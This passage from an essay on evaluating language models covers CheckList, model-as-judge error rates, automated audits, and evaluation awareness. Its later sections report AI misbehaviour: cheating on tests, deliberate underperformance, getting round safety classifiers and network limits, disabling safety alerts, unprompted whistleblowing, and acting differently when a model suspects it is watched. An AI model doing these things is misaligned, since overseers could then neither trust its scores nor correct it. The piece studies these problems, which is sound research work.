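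Ribeiro and Lundberg ran tests like these on 60 emails, half written by ChatGPT and half from the archive of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Instructions to shorten an email almost always produced a shorter one, but 8.3% of the shortened emails (5 of the 60) had lost important information. Rewording an instruction to extract the tasks from each email changed the list of tasks in 16.7% of cases.

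The assistant did worst on a simpler instruction, which was to decline each email politely. It failed 53.3% of the time, mostly because it didn't write a reply at all. The researchers point out that this has little to do with its ability to write a polite refusal, and that a better prompt could fix it. Ribeiro and colleagues had given the same warning about CheckList's tests.

Ribeiro and Lundberg then showed ChatGPT some of the emails that had lost information and asked it for more that would cause the same problem. The failure rate rose from 8.3% to 23.5% on the new emails. A rate of 23.5% is what 4 failures in 17 emails would give, and with numbers that small the increase could easily be chance. They say they don't have enough data to know whether ChatGPT had found a real pattern.

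### A model as judge

A program can measure an email's length, but deciding whether the email has lost important information requires judgment, so Ribeiro and Lundberg gave that job to ChatGPT as well. Their evaluator received the two texts and a question such as "Do the texts have the same meaning?" It had to answer with a single word, yes or no, and gave a reason only if the answer was not the expected one.

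The argument for having a model check its own work, which sounds circular, is that judging a text is often easier than writing one. A writer has to plan and satisfy every requirement at once, while a judge can consider one requirement at a time. In a toy example, ChatGPT had to write texts that began with an adverb, and it began one with "Great", which isn't an adverb. As a judge, it answered correctly on all four texts it was given.

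But this isn't always true. In the same post, GPT-4 compared two models' solutions to quadratic equations and couldn't reliably choose the right one, even for an equation it could solve itself. So a developer has to test the judge on outputs a person has already marked before trusting it.

Ribeiro and Lundberg also say which mistakes matter more. If a judge misses some failures, the test is less thorough. If it reports failures that aren't there, the developer stops believing the test. False alarms are a particular problem when failures are rare. Let $r$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the share of real failures that the judge catches, and $a$ the share of good outputs that it wrongly rejects. The share of reported failures that are real is then

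$$\frac{s\,r}{s\,r + a\,(1-r)}$$

Suppose the model fails 5% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs. Of 1,000 outputs, 50 are bad and the judge flags 45, but it also flags about 48 of the 950 good ones. More than half the reported failures are false alarms, and the measured failure rate is 9% instead of 5%. If the judge wrongly rejects only 1% of good outputs, 83% of the reported failures are real. A low failure rate like the 8.3% for shortened emails therefore depends heavily on the judge's accuracy.

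Another problem falls outside the argument about judging and writing. If ChatGPT treats a deadline as unimportant, it may drop the deadline when it shortens the email and then, as the judge, report that nothing important is missing. In one of the post's examples, Marco writes that Scott will have to do a demo without him, but in the shortened version Marco says only that he can't do it. The evaluator accepted the two as having the same meaning. Most people might agree, but Scott could reasonably think the demo was cancelled.

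The post's best answer is to decide what is important before the model sees the email. Ribeiro and Lundberg took one task, "Don't forget to water the plants", had ChatGPT paraphrase it ten times, and asked for emails that contained one of these paraphrases. This made the output much easier to check, because they only had to see whether it mentioned watering the plants. The assistant missed the task in 4 of 10 emails and reported that there was nothing to do. This is again a minimum functionality test, because the tester has put a known right answer in the input, even though the output is free text.

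*PromptPex* (2025) automates more of the process. It treats a prompt as software, extracts a list of specific requirements from it, and generates tests intended to make a model break them. Across 22 prompts and four models, its tests caused more invalid outputs than those from a carefully built generator that also used a language model. The result compares ways of generating tests, so it doesn't measure how often any model fails in normal use, but it does show that models in 2025 sometimes still broke explicit instructions.

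The metamorphic tests by Cho and colleagues and the negation prompts by Zhou and colleagues suggest the same conclusion, but neither study shows whether the best current systems have these faults.

### From written tests to automated audits

AdaTest had a language model suggest single sentences, while newer tools have one conduct whole conversations. Anthropic released one of these tools, Petri, as open-source software in October 2025. In Petri, an auditor model talks to the target, which is the model under test, and a judge model reads the resulting conversation.

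A researcher starts with a seed instruction, a short, plain-language description of a situation to explore. For example, the researcher might ask the auditor to find out whether the target will hide a mistake from its employer. The auditor plans a scenario, writes the background instructions that the target will see, and then plays the user. If the scenario needs a company's email system, the auditor invents one and makes up the results whenever the target tries to search it or send a message.

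The auditor reacts to what the target does. If the target behaves well, the auditor can apply more pressure, or rewind the conversation and try something else. When the conversation ends, the judge reads the transcript and scores it on dimensions such as deception and flattery of the user. The researcher then reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Because many conversations run at the same time, a person can explore dozens of situations in the time it would take to write a few by hand.

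Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. When given a job in an invented organization and evidence of wrongdoing, some models tried to report it to outsiders, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as a company putting clean water into the ocean. Anthropic's researchers suggested that the models were responding more to the pattern of a cover-up story than to any actual harm. CheckList had revealed a similar problem in BERT, which relied on shared names when it labeled two different questions as duplicates.

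Petri is meant for exploration, and its auditor takes each conversation in a different direction, so its scores are poorly suited to measuring how often a behavior occurs. Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, is meant to measure that frequency. It starts from a description of one behavior, works out what would count as an example, generates many scenarios that might elicit the behavior, runs them, and has a judge score each one. Petri's role is roughly that of AdaTest, which searches for faults, while Bloom's is closer to that of CheckList, which measures a fault somebody has already named.

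These audits have also changed what developers publish. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it releases with new models, include results from automated audits. They give separate scores for categories such as deception, flattery and cooperation with misuse, alongside earlier models' scores. Readers can see, for example, whether a new model flatters users less but is no more honest, which a single total would hide. But a category's score is usually an average of a judge's ratings over scenarios that the developer chose, so it doesn't measure how often the model deceives people in real conversations. HateCheck's total doesn't measure a moderation system's accuracy for the same reason.

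### What CheckList anticipated

CheckList already included some of the steps of an automated audit. Its users named what they wanted to test, wrote cases for it, and reported a separate result for each named item, using only the model's outputs. An automated audit does the same and has the same main weakness, since it covers only the situations that a person or a model thought to describe.

The categories in CheckList are skills, such as handling negation, and a failure means that the model can't do something. Deception and flattery, which later evaluations test for, are tendencies. A model that flatters its users may be capable of criticism, so these evaluations have to measure how often it flatters, which can depend on who is asking and what is at stake. A few short sentences from a template can't vary those conditions.

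CheckList was also designed for single predictions. Current models work as agents that carry out long tasks by running programs, reading the results and deciding what to do next. An agent with an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step would look excellent if each step were tested on its own, but it would have a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake in 100 steps. In practice the steps aren't independent, because an early mistake changes everything the agent sees afterwards, and the agent may notice the mistake and repair it. Testers therefore have to examine the whole run, and they may not be able to write down beforehand what a correct run looks like.

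In CheckList, a model's failure proves more than its success. The opposite is true in tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a weapon or breaking into computers. A model that fails to break into a company's network may be unable to do it, or the tester may have given it a poor prompt, too little time or the wrong tools. Developers therefore have to work hard to help the model succeed before a failure is reassuring, and the CheckList method doesn't cover this.

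Every CheckList result, like every audit, depends on the model behaving the same way in testing as in use. Ribeiro and colleagues had no reason to doubt this in 2020, because a sentiment classifier gives "The food is not poor" the same label whether the sentence comes from a customer or a tester. A model that can follow a plan over a hundred steps might behave strategically and treat a tester differently from a customer.

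## What does a passed test show when the model can recognize tests?

The classifiers that Ribeiro and colleagues tested in 2020 had no way to recognize a tester. They kept no memory of earlier inputs and followed no plan, and their training did not reward identifying who wrote a text.

A classifier could still do worse on test sentences because they looked unusual, as BERT did on CheckList's negated sentences, but it would have given the same wrong label to a customer who typed one of them. For a system to behave well only under inspection, somebody had to build it that way, as Slack and colleagues did with their lending model. It made racist decisions on real applications but sent LIME's artificial ones to a harmless substitute model.

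Training could produce a similar switch in current language models without anyone intending it. Developers train these models partly by rewarding responses that score well, and a model that can infer how a task will be graded may score better. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) points out that capability and safety benchmarks both assume that a model's behavior in a test is informative about its behavior in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, threatens this assumption. The paper describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

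### How often models recognize tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, published a study that included o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning (called a chain of thought) before answering. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a follow-up on OpenAI's research blog, traced how often versions of o3 from different points in training wrote that they were in an alignment test. During one stage of training, the rate on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%.

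That stage rewarded success at difficult tasks and came before any safety training. The alignment tests put the model in invented situations. In one, it had to record values that broke a limit, to see whether it would falsify them. The rate is the share of runs in which the chain of thought included a statement like "This looks like a test of alignment". The model had not trained on these tests, and it made no such statements on tests of ability, so it hadn't just learned to use the phrase everywhere. When asked afterwards to tell tests from real conversations, it did not do significantly better than before. Training may therefore have made the model more inclined to mention testing, rather than better at recognizing it.

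A rate based on written statements misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic looked for unspoken recognition in Claude Mythos Preview with a tool that turns a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into short English descriptions. Anthropic ran automated audits and removed those that openly mentioned testing. Of the model's replies in the remaining audits, 7.6% showed evaluation awareness, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In one audit, a simulated customer asked a shopping assistant to buy highly enriched uranium. The model refused and wrote about nuclear proliferation, while the description of its activations included "safety evaluation context". Among about 2,700 replies from real programming work inside the company, seven showed unspoken awareness. Anthropic notes that real situations with higher stakes might produce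 more false suspicions.

Evaluation awareness appears to be rising. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found it in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures count whole transcripts and use a different scoring method, so they can't be compared with the 7.6%.

### Recognizing a test and acting on it

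A model can recognize every test and still behave exactly as it would with a customer. Let $r_T$ be the share of tests that the model takes for tests, and $r_U$ the share of real tasks that it mistakes for tests. Let $p_1$ be its pass rate when it suspects a test and $p_0$ its pass rate when it doesn't. If the tasks are otherwise alike, the gap between its pass rate in testing and in use is

$$P_T - P_U = (r_T - r_U)(p_1 - p_0)$$

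Suppose a model recognizes half of all tests and mistakes 1% of real tasks for tests. It behaves properly 99% of the time when it suspects a test and 90% of the time otherwise. It will then pass 94.5% of tests but behave properly on only 90.1% of real tasks. Its failure rate on tests is 5.5%, little more than half the 9.9% on real tasks. If the model behaved properly equally often whether or not it suspected a test, the two failure rates would be the same, however often it recognized tests.

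The rise from 2% to 20.6% concerns only $r_T$. To estimate $p_1 - p_0$, researchers have to compare how models behave with and without the suspicion of a test, and such comparisons have produced different results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that in the Apollo and OpenAI study, adding or removing statements about testing in the chain of thought changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who made similar changes to the chains of thought of open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Nayan and colleagues in which recognizing a test and acting on that recognition varied independently.

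Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences between models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in which two Claude models were given a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1 cheated 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it. Because the line told the models they were being tested, the experiment doesn't measure how often Fable 5.2 would recognize a test on its own.

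Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model may refuse a harmful request because it recognizes a safety test, or comply because it assumes the request is hypothetical and has no real consequences.

*OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026) describes a study in which OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the same models' behavior in similar situations from real programming work. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

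The models' success rate depended heavily on what they thought the test measured. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately. But if the pattern holds, developers can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every test score is too high.

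Anthropic's 43% figure should in principle reflect behavior, because a transcript counts only if the model's suspicion of a test shaped one of its choices. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the suspicion made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell which way to adjust the audit results.

### One set of runs, three measurements

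A model that works as an agent can also pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, saw this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. METR reports a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR's estimate depends on how it scores these attempts, as the table shows.

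| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs of the same model. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the resulting interval extends beyond five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of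 its conclusions.

The same problem affects a simple pass rate. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task, solving it properly in 40, cheating in 30 and failing in 30. Its pass rate is 40% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 57% if they discard those attempts and 70% if they count them as successes. This choice did not arise in CheckList, because a classifier that can only return a label cannot search for the expected answer. An agent's pass rate means little unless the tester explains how cheating was scored and how hard anyone looked for it. Even METR's strictest estimate removes only the cheating that METR detected.

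According to METR, how much a model cheats also depends partly on the wording of the task and the instructions around it. A low cheating rate under one set of instructions therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate under another.

### More realistic tests

Developers can respond to evaluation awareness by making tests harder to recognize. OpenAI builds some tests from anonymized real conversations, but it has to simulate the tools in them, and Infobae reports the company's warning that a model may notice inconsistencies in the simulated results. OpenAI also says that models get better at this with each generation, so a newer model may recognize a test that its predecessor did not.

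Testers may also be improving the wrong details. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that a model's awareness of being tested depends on whether the task is plausible, rather than on how realistic the surrounding scenario is. An invented company with a convincing email archive won't do much to disguise a test if no employee would ever request the task.

Developers can also build tests from failures that have already happened. After incidents with a model that works on long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal use and turned the observed failures into tests. It reports that improving on these tests led to safer behavior in real use. This is good evidence that the tests were relevant, although it comes from the developer. However, each failure has to happen before anyone can write a test for it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also warn that repeatedly turning caught failures into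 tests, then improving the model on them, may favor models that misbehave only when nobody is likely to notice.

### Monitoring real use

Developers can avoid the problem of artificial tests by watching what a model does in ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes how the company monitored its internal use of the model. The monitoring caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. All of these attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task. Few test writers would have thought of all these cases, and because they came from real use, no one had to make them look real.

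A rate below 0.01% could still mean nearly 1,000 incidents in ten million responses, and it counts only the incidents that monitoring detects. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. The company took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

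An agent may also interfere with monitoring, even by accident. Infobae describes an OpenAI case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and switched off the safety alerts.

Monitoring doesn't fully solve the recognition problem either. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model that behaves well mainly because it expects to be checked may behave badly when it believes its actions aren't recorded, for example when a customer's privacy settings limit what the developer keeps.

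### Evidence from inside the model

Evaluation awareness is particularly hard to measure with black-box methods. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes that asking a model whether something looks like a test may suggest that it is. Reading the chain of thought avoids that problem, but a model can stop mentioning tests while still recognizing them. In the log-falsification test, the share of o3's runs with reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% late in the ability-focused stage of training to 2.7% in the released model. The share with misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the intended reasons or learned not to write down unintended ones.

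Activations offer a separate source of evidence. Heidari and colleagues looked for an internal signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations in six open-weight models and found one in each. At the best layer, the signal ranked a random test prompt and a random real prompt in the right order more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of evaluation awareness, and the signal barely predicted which responses did. Searching only the text would have missed most of whatever the signal represents. The signal may partly reflect differences in style, since benchmark questions and real chats differ in many ways.

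Finding a signal doesn't show that it affects behavior. To test that, researchers have to change the signal, as Anthropic did with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers compared the model's activations on descriptions of an agent that recognizes a test with those on similar descriptions in which the agent does not. The difference gave them a direction in the activations associated with recognizing tests. They found two more directions in the same way, one for sensitivity to monitoring and one for behaving differently when observed. They then suppressed each direction during the automated audits. As a control, they repeated the process with directions unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

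Suppressing the three directions made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased its misaligned behavior. Cooperation with people trying to misuse the model increased the most. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with the directions suppressed, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did normally.

Anthropic was trying to estimate $p_0$ in the formula, the pass rate when the model doesn't suspect a test. The result suggests that the ordinary audits made this version look somewhat better than it was. Alternatively, noticing a test and noticing a suspicious request may involve some of the same activations. Suppressing them might then make the model worse at detecting misuse in general, including by real customers, and the experiment would exaggerate the effect of evaluation awareness.

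The technique has worked on a model known to behave differently in tests and in use. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to write its code differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did in use. But when Schoen and Nitishinskaya tried a similar adjustment on o3, the results were mixed. In some tests, pushing the activations in either direction removed the misaligned actions, which suggests that the model's behavior did not depend on the distinction between tests and real use. Internal evidence is therefore useful for checking behavioral tests but can't yet replace them. It also requires access that customers of a commercial service don't have.

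### What failures and passes still establish

An observed failure is evidence of a fault, whether or not the model treated the task as a possible test. Hsu and Arnesen's models ignored warnings, and they sometimes misclassify real work as a test, so the same error could occur with a user. But evaluation awareness makes the failure rate in tests an unreliable estimate of the rate in real use, and in their study the test rate was too high.

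A pass supports a weaker conclusion when the model can recognize tests. If a model passes 500 tasks drawn at random from real use, the usual calculation puts its failure rate below 0.6% with 95% confidence. But suppose it recognized 450 of them as tests and always behaves well when it recognizes one. Only the other 50 passes are then evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test, and the upper limit on its failure rate in those cases rises to 6%. If it recognized all 500, the passes would set no limit on that rate, and adding thousands of similar tests wouldn't help.

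How much it matters that a model can recognize tests depends on what the test measures. Recognizing a CheckList sentence doesn't give a model a skill it lacks, so a model that correctly labels hundreds of new sentences with negation at the end can handle that kind of negation. Tests of tendencies are more vulnerable, because a model needs no new skill to refuse harmful requests only when they look like tests. In tests of dangerous abilities, a failure may not mean that the model lacks the ability. When OpenAI and Apollo Research told the released version of o3 that a high score would prevent its deployment, it deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of runs.

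Even a clear improvement between models can be ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR says it could become more concerned if a future model showed far fewer such faults, since the model might have learned to evade detection.
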